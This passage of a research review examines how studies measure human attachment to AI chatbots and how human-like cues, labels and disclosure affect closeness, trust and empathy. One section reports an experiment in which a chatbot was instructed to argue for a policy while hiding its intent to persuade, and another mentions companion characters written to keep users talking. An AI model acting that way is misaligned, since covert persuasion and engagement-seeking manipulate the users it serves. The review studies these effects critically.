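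One reason to suspect this is that agreeing with any HAABI statement raises the score. Chen and colleagues also wrote statements that counted in the opposite direction, such as that the AI is ultimately just a program, but they dropped them all because the answers to them formed a separate group. They attributed this to the reversed wording. Another possible explanation is that many users feel close to a chatbot while believing that it is just a program. If so, the dropped statements measured something important about those users.

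Some statements cause a different problem, because they depend on what the chatbot can do:

| Statement | Source | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it" | Chen and colleagues | The chatbot expresses emotions |
| Being "heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me" after an update | Chen and colleagues | The chatbot remembers the user |
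| "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" | Fang and colleagues | The chatbot can seem to withdraw |
| "I felt that the AI really understands me" | Kirk and colleagues | The user thinks a chatbot can understand |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | Kirk and colleagues | Only that the user has talked to it |

If an experiment compares a chatbot that expresses emotions with one that never does, users of the second have no occasion to comfort it, so they will tend to score lower on the first statement even if they are just as fond of their chatbot. Expressions of emotion would then look like a cause of attachment, although part of the difference came from the questionnaire. The same problem arises when the statement about being recognised is used to compare chatbots with and without memory. Researchers comparing designs would do better to choose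 statements that make equal sense for every version, and to report results for each statement so that readers can see which ones produced the difference.

### What people do

Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems, since a user can return to a chatbot without holding any view about its mind. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or say goodbye to the AI. The pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye did so in their own time.

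Users who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100), so the two measures are related. However, relationship-seeking chatbots raised average reported distress without raising the share of users who said goodbye. A goodbye can express politeness or curiosity as well as attachment, and someone who finds parting painful may skip it. News of a shutdown may also arouse sympathy that the user wouldn't otherwise have felt. To see how much was politeness, Kirk and colleagues offered the same choice to people who had used the chatbot only once. These people said goodbye less often, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the shorter study.

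Unpaid use after a study ends would be more convincing evidence, but researchers would have to leave the chatbot running and keep recording its use. Kirk and colleagues instead asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. This measures intention, and it concerns AI in general rather than the chatbot participants had just lost access to.

Time spent with a chatbot is easy to record but hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues asked participants for at least five minutes a day, and the average was 5.32, so most of that time shows only that people followed instructions. Counting messages instead would make comparisons between text and voice unfair, because people may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time aloud. Time is also a poor indicator of what the conversation was for. In Chen and colleagues' survey, HAABI scores correlated at 0.27 with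 daily time and at 0.44 with the share of use that was emotional.

Researchers can also measure how much users disclose about themselves. Fang and colleagues had a language model score messages from 1 to 3 for personal information, thoughts and feelings, using criteria that other researchers had written for human judges. Mentioning one's age and job scores 2 for information, and describing years of insomnia scores 3. However, disclosure is a doubtful sign of attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy after exchanging a few sentences with his chatbot, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial people felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts even with the coldest chatbots. A chatbot that asks more personal questions will also get more personal answers, whether or not users become attached to it.

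### Dependence and harm

Attachment, dependence and harm are easy to confuse because the same scales often cover aspects of all three. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared existing dependence scales with whether young adults considered themselves dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent.

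Even these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on the scales, including the five about emotional dependence that Fang and colleagues had used. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's. They came closer to agreeing that they always need chatbots to be available, with a median of 2.5, compared with 1 for everyone else. People who felt more dependent still tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 on the dependence statements that best separated the groups. But counting only people who agreed with the statements would have missed most of the 74.

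Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't fit users' experience and that new ones should be based on it. They are probably right about dependence in general, but when participants explained what they meant by dependence, they mostly described using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over schoolwork, coding and decisions. Some also relied on chatbots to calm down or sort through their feelings, but only five of the 74 reported using them for companionship. A student who can't start an essay without a chatbot may be quite dependent on it and feel nothing for it, so a low score for *emotional* dependence would be correct. It would be a more serious mistake to treat that student's "yes, I'm dependent" as evidence of attachment.

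The dependent group also used chatbots more often, typically several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other group. Session length didn't distinguish the two groups, so long sessions would be a poor warning sign of this kind of dependence.

Dependence needn't be harmful either. Milton and colleagues reminded participants that people depend on glasses to see. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes harms such as lost sleep, but it also counts turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, which could be a problem or a help. Kirk and colleagues classed people as showing signs of dependency if their separation distress rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. They then calculated a "number needed to harm", a medical term for how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. Here "harm" means showing that pattern, which someone could do while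 sleeping, working and seeing friends as before.

Evidence of benefit can be circular too. Chen and colleagues found that HAABI scores correlated at 0.53 with "flourishing", but they measured it by asking whether interacting with the AI gave life meaning or made the future look brighter. People who love their chatbot are likely to say yes. Questions about people's lives that don't mention the chatbot are better, and both trials also used them. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and contact with friends and family, and Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, both before and after the month of conversations.

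## One-session experiments that change one human-like cue at a time

Most experiments on single cues last only a few minutes and end with questions about how human the chatbot seemed and whether people liked or trusted it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a common way to sort cues into identity cues such as a name, verbal cues such as small talk and self-disclosure, and nonverbal cues such as emojis and response delay. Researchers often change several cues at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

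### Names and pictures

A human name by itself seems to have very little effect on how human-like people find a chatbot. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for advice on investing their savings. Its eight versions combined a human name ("David") or a code ("bot#156"), a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and a human-like or machine-like communication style. Averaged over the other two cues, the human name raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.007 points on a seven-point scale. The photo of a person added 0.204 points, which was borderline significant, and the human-like communication style added 0.290.

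A human name and photo may work only if the chatbot also communicates like a human. When the chatbot communicated like a machine, the version with a human name and photo scored slightly lower (by 0.08) than the version that was machine-like in every way. Giving it a human-like style as well raised its score by 0.65.

Other experiments have changed the name along with something else. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, compared "Jamie", shown with a cartoon silhouette of a person, with "AI-Bot-002", shown with a picture of a robot. People rated Jamie as more human, with an average of 3.64 out of 7 compared with 3.21 for AI-Bot-002. If Reani and colleagues are right about names, the picture probably caused most of that difference.

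Giving a chatbot a human backstory can make people like it less. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a charity's chatbot introduce itself to students as Benji, who loved animals and had worked at the shelter for two years. They report that this made it seem more human, but students liked it less and donated no more. Donations had little room to rise, since 82% of the 76 students gave the full $10. The researchers also dropped ten students who failed a check on whether they had noticed the name and avatar, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. The dislike is still plausible, because students may have resented the pretence that a chatbot had worked at a shelter.

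### "I" and a synthetic voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of removing the word "I" from a chatbot's answers. Its 2,165 American participants saw a simulated chatbot answer 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half of the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard them in a synthetic voice.

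The voice made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. Using "I" had no effect on this score. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, but people rated its individual answers as more accurate when they heard them. Using "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. There is no good reason to expect these opposite effects, so they may be due to chance.

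A later paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), used the same two cues and compared four generations among 1,530 American adults. According to the abstract published by Google Research, speech increased anthropomorphism similarly in every generation, and "I" again had no overall effect. The two papers may share participants, so the second may not be independent confirmation.

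These experiments are a weak test of "I". The word appeared once per answer, in a stock phrase, and participants clicked a button to ask questions that the researchers had written. Real chatbots use it far more often. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and first-person pronouns were so much more common than other signs of personhood that the researchers plotted them separately. Without "I", a chatbot also can't easily make other human-like statements, such as "I missed you", so a ban on the pronoun might have effects that don't show up when researchers swap one word in "Here's what I found".

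### Emotional language and emojis

What a chatbot expresses matters much more than what it is called. In a study by Li and colleagues, 244 participants labelled images together with a chatbot that suggested correct labels for the first 12 images and wrong ones for the last eight. The chatbot then apologised and blamed its working conditions, such as dust, poor cooling and long hours. One version described these conditions neutrally, while the other expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness. On average, participants rated the neutral version 2.70 out of 7 for anthropomorphism and the emotional version 4.14. Emojis raised the average rating only from 3.20 to 3.65.

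Part of the large difference may come from the questionnaire. One of its seven items was about whether the chatbot could experience emotions, and participants had an obvious reason to agree if their chatbot had just complained that the dust was disgusting. But emotional language also raised participants' ratings of their own feelings, such as compassion and tenderness, from 3.26 to 4.77 out of 7. The human name and picture raised these ratings from 3.71 to 4.34, while emojis had no clear effect.

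Li and colleagues also scored participants' replies from 1 (ignoring or denying the chatbot's feelings) to 9 (openly comforting it). All three cues led to more comforting replies, and emojis had the largest effect, even though they hadn't clearly made people more sympathetic. Perhaps people match a chatty partner's style and write something kind without feeling much sympathy.

With about 30 people per version, the experiment was too small to settle whether the three cues reinforce each other, either in the original scores or in their logarithms, which the researchers analysed. Converted back to the original scale, a typical score was 1.7 with none of the cues, between 2.3 and 2.5 with any single cue, and 4.4 with all three. Adding the three separate increases to 1.7 would give only 3.8, which suggests that the cues reinforce each other. On the logarithmic scale, however, the three cues together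 had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Two other experiments also found effects of verbal cues. *Wild Narratives* (2024) tested verbal, nonverbal and identity cues in chatbots that represented animals. Verbal cues increased empathy only slightly (from 3.92 to 4.12 on the measure of understanding another's feelings), while emojis moved some participants and got in the way for others. None of the cues changed attitudes towards horses, so what people felt during the conversation did not carry over to real animals. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, an assistant with human-like verbal cues seemed far more human than one without them, by 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). The difference in students' positive emotions was even larger, at 2.28. That is a very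 large effect for a change of wording, and it may mean that the control version was unpleasantly flat.

Expressing the results in standard deviations makes it easier to compare experiments that used different scales:

| Cue | Experiment | Increase in perceived human-likeness (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Human name | Reani and colleagues | 0.01 |
| Photo of a person | Reani and colleagues | 0.13 |
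| Human name and picture together | Li and colleagues | 0.30 |
| "I" in a stock phrase | Cohn and colleagues | No clear effect |
| Synthetic voice added to text | Cohn and colleagues | 0.17 |
| Human-like style, including pauses | Reani and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Emojis | Li and colleagues | 0.31 |
| Emotional language | Li and colleagues | 1.14 |

Emotional language stands out, but the tasks were very different. A chatbot has many more occasions to express sadness when explaining its failures than when recommending an investment.

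### A six-country test of surface design and social behaviour

The largest of these experiments let people talk freely. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, who chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes and then explained what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (22%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it. Researchers who use only questionnaires may therefore be measuring ideas that users rarely think about during a conversation.

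In Study 2, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built four versions of the chatbot from the features that people had noticed. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and told all of them that they were talking to a language model. The experiment crossed two factors:

| | Machine-like version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Surface design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, fast and steady replies | Human emoji, a local equivalent of the name "Alex", informal tone, emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
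| Social behaviour | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks personal follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

Human-like surface design alone raised ratings by 0.204 points on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, compared with the version that was machine-like in both surface design and social behaviour. Human-like social behaviour alone raised them by 0.181 points, and the two together raised them by 0.386. The combined effect is almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, so the best estimate of the interaction is close to zero. But the reported confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.19 points for the interaction, roughly the size of either separate effect, so the estimate is imprecise.

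An increase of 0.386 points is about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest for a change in so many features at once. But all four versions ran on GPT-4o, which converses fluently however it is instructed, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call this a conservative test. Their rules against deception also kept the chatbot in the first study from directly claiming a body or emotions. So although the most human-like version was warm, it was probably not a fair stand-in for a companion app whose character says it loves the user.

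The human-like design changed impressions of personality more than impressions of ability. Seven of ten ratings went up, but the ratings for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

Users of the most human-like version also sent more messages than users of the most machine-like one, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. (The paper's text refers to the number of messages, but the graph's caption refers to their length.) This result matters to companies that want people to keep chatting, but it is weak evidence of fondness. The sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer. The chatbot and its users also both wrote more, so each may have encouraged the other.

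Trust did not change. To measure it with real stakes, the researchers gave participants 100 points, exchangeable for money, and asked how many they wanted to send to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times the points they sent, then chose how many to return. People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like and the most machine-like versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 or more. Self-reported trust didn't increase significantly either.

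This is good evidence that a few minutes of friendly conversation don't make people hand over more money in such a game. But the researchers had told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. That gave them a good reason to hold back, however charming it was, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that seems to be on their side. People can also be attached to someone they wouldn't trust with money.

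### Brazil and Japan

The same experiment's closest measure of attachment was whether people thought the chatbot "would make for a good friend". In Brazil, human-like design made people more likely to say yes. They also engaged more, reported more trust and were keener to use the chatbot again. In Japan, people who got the human-like surface design without the social behaviour were less likely to see the chatbot as a friend, less keen to use it again and less trusting.

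Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a human-like machine seems fake because they are familiar with such machines. That is a guess, and it should apply to the warm version too, yet the reported backlash was to the version with a human name and emojis but a factual manner. A simpler explanation would be that the name and emojis clash with the factual manner, which might annoy people in any country.

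The researchers warn that the country results are exploratory and do not support definite conclusions about particular countries. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but the overall effect on perceived human-likeness was about 0.32. This effect was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India and Japan, though it could well be the same size in all six. The graphs of the other outcomes contain 108 estimates, from six countries, six outcomes and three human-like versions. About five of these would be significant by chance even if design had no effect anywhere. Several Brazilian results point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent, because someone who enjoys a conversation will tend to give high ratings on all the questions.

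If the contrast between Brazil and Japan holds up, the same feature could increase attachment in one country and reduce it in another, which would make it even harder to divide responsibility between the design and the user. This contrast is separate from the finding that people in some countries see chatbots as more human to begin with.

### Reading someone else's conversation

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested many more behaviours, but without real users in the conversations. The researchers had a language model write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, they instructed it to include one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or a personal history, or implying a romance with the user. Other conversations had no such instruction, or had the chatbot dismiss the user's feelings or point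 out that it was an AI. The researchers then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, to rate the chatbots.

Companionship behaviours made the chatbots slightly less likable, by 0.08 points in the first study and 0.04 in the second. People also trusted them less as sources of information. In the second study, the chatbots even seemed less human. Claims of a relationship with the user lowered ratings most consistently, reducing every rating in both studies. In one example, the chatbot begins a remark about fostering critical thinking with "Well, my darling".

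The averages are tiny, partly because the comparison chatbot often used validating language too. An automated check found such language in 57% of the conversations where it had not been requested. The averages also combine very different behaviours. Few people would enjoy being called "darling" by a search tool, but they might not mind hearing that their bad mood is understandable.

More importantly, reading a stranger's conversation is very different from having one. Affectionate messages between partners often look silly to everyone else. Raters in the study found real conversations from a forum for Replika, a companion app, less natural than the simulated ones, which hints at this difference. Replika has many devoted users, so a conversation that seems fake to outsiders may still matter a great deal to the person having it. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits conclusions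 about people who use chatbots directly. Their results can help predict first impressions or public reactions to a transcript, but they can't show that companionship behaviours make users less attached.

### Why results on trust disagree

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable to human-like design than the experiments above. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* combined 82 samples from 42 articles and found that anthropomorphism improved customers' responses but didn't reduce their negative attitudes. Emotional messages and cues that convey a social presence were among the things that made chatbots seem human. *Talking body* summarises two older meta-analyses, one of robots and the other of robots, chatbots and other service agents combined. Both found positive effects on trust. By contrast, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled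 systems* reviewed a handful of experiments that changed human-like features and found mixed results. Several showed no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions.

Studies may disagree partly because some compare designs and others compare users' impressions. In Reani and colleagues' study, people who saw their investment chatbot as more human reported considerably more emotional trust in it, with a correlation of 0.59, yet none of the three design cues significantly changed trust. A review that combines correlations between users' impressions and trust will find that anthropomorphism goes with trust, even if redesigning the chatbot would barely affect trust.

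Reani and colleagues think that the cues increase trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. This could be true, but their experiment was probably too small to show it. The human-like style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.59 between perceived human-likeness and trust were causal, trust would rise by only about 0.10 standard deviations, and an experiment with 1,256 people would miss an effect of that size about half the time. But the correlation may also reflect differences between users. Someone who generally likes technology might give high ratings for both human-likeness and trust, whatever name or photo the chatbot has.

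Ratings of human-likeness had a standard deviation of 1.64 points in this experiment, while the average ratings of the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.57. People's ratings therefore varied far more than the average shifted between designs. Some of that variation is measurement error, and the eight versions covered only a narrow range of possible designs, so it doesn't follow that users matter more than design in general. But the results suggest that most of the differences between users will remain if designers change only a chatbot's name and photo.

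### What remains untested for attachment

Trust and liking are poor substitutes for attachment, because people can trust or like something without missing it when it's gone. A few experiments have come closer to measuring attachment. Li and colleagues recorded whether people comforted a chatbot. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes a 2018 experiment by Araujo in which a human name and informal language affected customers' emotional connection with the company that used the chatbot, rather than with the chatbot itself. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, asked about closeness directly. Across more than 2,000 interactions, warmth and cognitive empathy (the ability to understand what someone feels) predicted how close people felt to a language model. Competence did too, even though it didn't predict how human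 the model seemed. If this holds for longer relationships, some users may become attached to a chatbot because it is good at helping them, and removing human-like cues would not prevent that.

None of these experiments measured the separate effect of a name, a picture, the word "I", emojis, an informal tone or a response delay on a lasting bond. The evidence is strongest for emotional language, but it shows only that participants sympathized with a chatbot that had just described its troubles.

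Response delay is the least understood of these cues. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed it along with the name, tone and emojis, and Reani and colleagues combined it with the wording of the replies. A pause with typing dots might suggest that someone is thinking, or it might just annoy users.

Results from a few minutes of use also may not hold over months. A photo that makes a chatbot seem slightly more human on the first day may go unnoticed by the tenth. The word "I" has no measurable effect in a stock phrase, but it might matter after hundreds of messages in which a chatbot refers to its own opinions, worries and plans.

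## Experiments that keep the chatbot fixed and change the user's beliefs or choices

Researchers can give everyone the same chatbot, or the same text, and vary only what they say about it beforehand. If two groups read identical words and one group feels closer to the writer, the difference must come from what the researchers told them.

Experiments that change users' beliefs about a chatbot don't isolate projection, because telling users one sentence about the chatbot may not change their loneliness or other dispositions. Users' beliefs also come partly from companies, which advertise their products as companions or assistants. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch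 no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that language models have capacities such as intentions and memory. So a company may be partly responsible for the effect of a user's belief, even if it doesn't change the chatbot.

### Describing the same chatbot as caring or manipulative

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used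 a version of ELIZA.

In the caring group, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% in the neutral group and 44% in the manipulative group. At most 21% of the neutral group can have thought the chatbot caring, since 79% thought it had no motives, so one sentence of description made a very large difference. The caring group also rated the chatbot's advice more highly. Some participants may have repeated what the researchers had told them, but their behaviour changed too. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote more positive messages, the chatbot replied more positively, and the difference grew as the conversation went on.

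The descriptions had more effect on users of GPT-3 than on users of ELIZA, so the effect of users' beliefs depended on the chatbot's design. This may be because a fluent chatbot gives people more material that seems to confirm what they expect.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) examines something closer to attachment. Participants read that an AI companion either had a mind or did not, talked to it for 15 minutes, and rated its suitability as a companion. The ratings varied with the description and with participants' prior beliefs about AI minds, and the size of these differences depended partly on participants' wellbeing. The researchers randomly assigned only the description.

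### Labelling the same words as human or AI

A stronger test is to let some people think that a person wrote the chatbot's words. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply from a language model, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

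In one of these studies, the label changed perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study with a newer model and found a difference of 0.47, but 272 participants are too few to show that the effect has grown. Replies labelled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10. Zhao found a clear gap in how much people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but not in how well they thought it understood them. People seem more willing to accept that a machine understands them than that it feels anything for them.

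Participants also preferred humans when they could choose. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately. This is weaker evidence about people who have nobody to wait for, and who may bond with a chatbot because it is available.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured closeness itself. They had 334 German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from six fictional students generated by Google's PaLM 2 language model. The researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance, so the partner could not adapt to the participant. They also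 varied whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI.

Participants rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pairs of overlapping circles. The average rating was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. Participants had also rated their closeness earlier, after three warm-up questions about things like their name and where they lived. Closeness rose from that earlier rating by 1.21 steps under the human label and 1.03 under the AI label. This implies that the groups were already about 0.27 steps apart before the personal questions began, so more than half of the final gap of 0.45 was there from the start of those questions.

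People who thought they were writing to an AI gave answers that were about 8% shorter. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that these participants were less motivated, which may also explain why they felt less close. The supposed AI claimed to be a 25-year-old student with a home town and a degree course, so the label might have a different effect with a chatbot that doesn't pretend to have a human life.

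In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) showed 307 people ten answers from a supposed "perfect match", all written by ChatGPT. Describing the match as human or AI made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest. An experiment of that size would miss an effect of 0.25 standard deviations about four times in ten, so the result doesn't contradict Kleinert and colleagues, but it does make a large effect unlikely.

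People may also respond to a label even when they say they don't believe it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which 22 people talked to the same chatbot twice, introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called "Sam". They wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, but rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Most suspected that both were chatbots. The sample is tiny, and the name changed along with the claim to be human.

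### Reminding people who already know

Users of companion apps generally know that they are talking to a machine, so a label saying so only reminds them. It may not have the effect it can have on people who believed they were talking to a person. Freire and colleagues call disclosure a basic safeguard but doubt that it is enough by itself.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent notice before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same notice and banner, plus the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade.

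The AI label had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 with it, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 5 points in how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Those who saw it learned nothing from it, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

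Revealing the instructions worked much better. It cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder than the label alone did. It gave people new information about what the chatbot was meant to do. The same may apply to companions. A devoted user already knows the companion is an AI, but might not know that the company wrote the character to keep them talking. However, this experiment lasted only a few messages, and what weakens a political argument may not weaken an emotional bond.

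Reminders could also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise policies, including some in New York and California, that require regular reminders. They argue that someone who feels isolated may feel even more alone on hearing that their one source of support isn't human. They also worry about suicidal users, and cite a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. That message doesn't show that a reminder played any part, but it is a good reason to test reminders carefully with vulnerable people before sending them to everyone.

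Laestadius and Campos-Castillo further suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. They reason that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. Both steps are plausible, but the experiments with labels don't support the first. Kleinert and colleagues' participants used about the same proportion of self-disclosing words under either label and wrote less to the "AI", and the 22 people in Dolan's report wrote more to "Sam". However, the topics were fairly safe ones, such as friendship, work and health, and someone with a shameful secret might well prefer to tell a machine.

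A reminder that comes from the chatbot itself also changes the conversation. Anthis and colleagues found that readers of simulated conversations liked a chatbot less, and had less confidence in what it said, when it pointed out that it was an AI. Readers may simply find such remarks tiresome. The research lacks a trial that randomly assigns attached users to receive reminders or not and measures their attachment and distress over several weeks.

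### How beliefs compare with cues

The effects of beliefs look modest when expressed in standard deviations:

| What differed | Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI label, in Rubin and colleagues' study | Perceived empathy | 0.34 |
| The same labels, in Zhao's replication | Perceived empathy | 0.47 |
| Human or AI label, in Kleinert and colleagues' study | Closeness | 0.25 |
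| AI label or no label, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study | Change of opinion | Less than 0.15 |
| Instructions revealed or no label, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study | Change of opinion | 0.25 |

These effects are similar in size to the effect of all the human-like features together in the six-country experiment, which raised perceived human-likeness by about a third of a standard deviation. They are larger than the effect of a human name alone and much smaller than the effect of 1.14 for a chatbot that complained about its working conditions. This comparison is only rough because perceived human-likeness is a different outcome from empathy or closeness.

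Kleinert and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they varied both the label and the text and measured closeness on one scale. The label made a difference of 0.45 steps. Answers from the language model produced 0.34 steps more closeness than answers from real students, but this difference was not statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the label or the text mattered more. Among people who thought their partner was human, the AI's text produced 0.63 steps more closeness, apparently because its characters revealed more about themselves. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant either.

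Knowing that a chatbot is a machine, rather than believing it is a person, probably weakens a new bond a little, but it clearly doesn't prevent one. People who know still respond to human-like cues. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues, with 163 and 158 Italians. Participants felt closer to an openly artificial chatbot when it was warm and empathetic than when it was factual. Asking deeper questions mattered less than the tone of the replies.

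UX Magazine describes a similar result from Castiello and colleagues, who told people that they would talk to a program with no mental life. Even so, 64% preferred a version that imitated their own personality to one with the opposite personality. Every participant was told that the program had no mental life, so there was no comparison group to support the magazine's conclusion that disclosure doesn't seem to affect how people respond. The experiment does show that design can matter a good deal after disclosure.

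### Characters that users make themselves

Researchers can also vary how much control users have over a chatbot's appearance. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no picture of the chatbot, some chose one of several ready-made animal pictures, and some described an animal in words and had an image generator draw it. Separately, the chatbot either kept a steady, friendly style or adjusted its style to the user's last five messages.

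People who had created a picture felt more rapport than people who had picked one, averaging 3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no picture, whose average seems to have been in between. The results could mean that creating a picture boosts rapport, as Brandt and Wang conclude, or equally that a stock picture reduces it. People with a stock picture did talk more about the AI system itself, as if evaluating a product. Those who made their own may have felt that it belonged to them, much as people value furniture more if they assembled it. They didn't rate the chatbot as significantly more human, so a sense of ownership might increase attachment without increasing anthropomorphism.

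Participants found the steady chatbot more personal, more human and more satisfying than the one that imitated their style, by 0.35 standard deviations for satisfaction. They even thought the steady chatbot adapted to them more. Rapport did not differ significantly. Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifting style made the chatbot seem to lack a stable character. This would fit with Castiello and colleagues' result, since their chatbots imitated a whole personality and stuck to it. But the imitation was also rather weak, because on average the adjusting chatbot matched users' language no more closely than the steady one did. Brandt and Wang measured seven outcomes, and neither the rapport difference nor the satisfaction difference would be significant after a strict correction for testing that many.

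Companion apps let users choose much more than a picture of an owl. On Character.AI, users can write a character's name, history and way of speaking, and some recreate people who have died. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by Character.AI users and found emotional attachment in about a fifth of them. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so this figure shouldn't be applied to all users.

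Suppose a woman writes a chatbot character based on her late brother, and it teases her and uses her childhood nickname. Anyone who reads the conversation can see the teasing and the nickname, so they are not projection. They are not quite designed human-likeness either, because the developer didn't write them. But the developer built the text box where she described him, trained a model that can play the part, and decided to allow characters based on the dead. The character depends on both her description and the company's model. Her grief then gives the nickname a meaning it would have for nobody else.

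To test whether people become more attached to chatbot characters they wrote themselves, researchers could ask people to write characters, then randomly give each person either their own character or one that somebody else had written. Both groups would talk to equally detailed characters, so any difference in attachment would come from having one's own. The researchers could add a third group, whose characters other people had written to their specifications, to learn how much of that difference comes from writing the character and how much from getting one that suits them.

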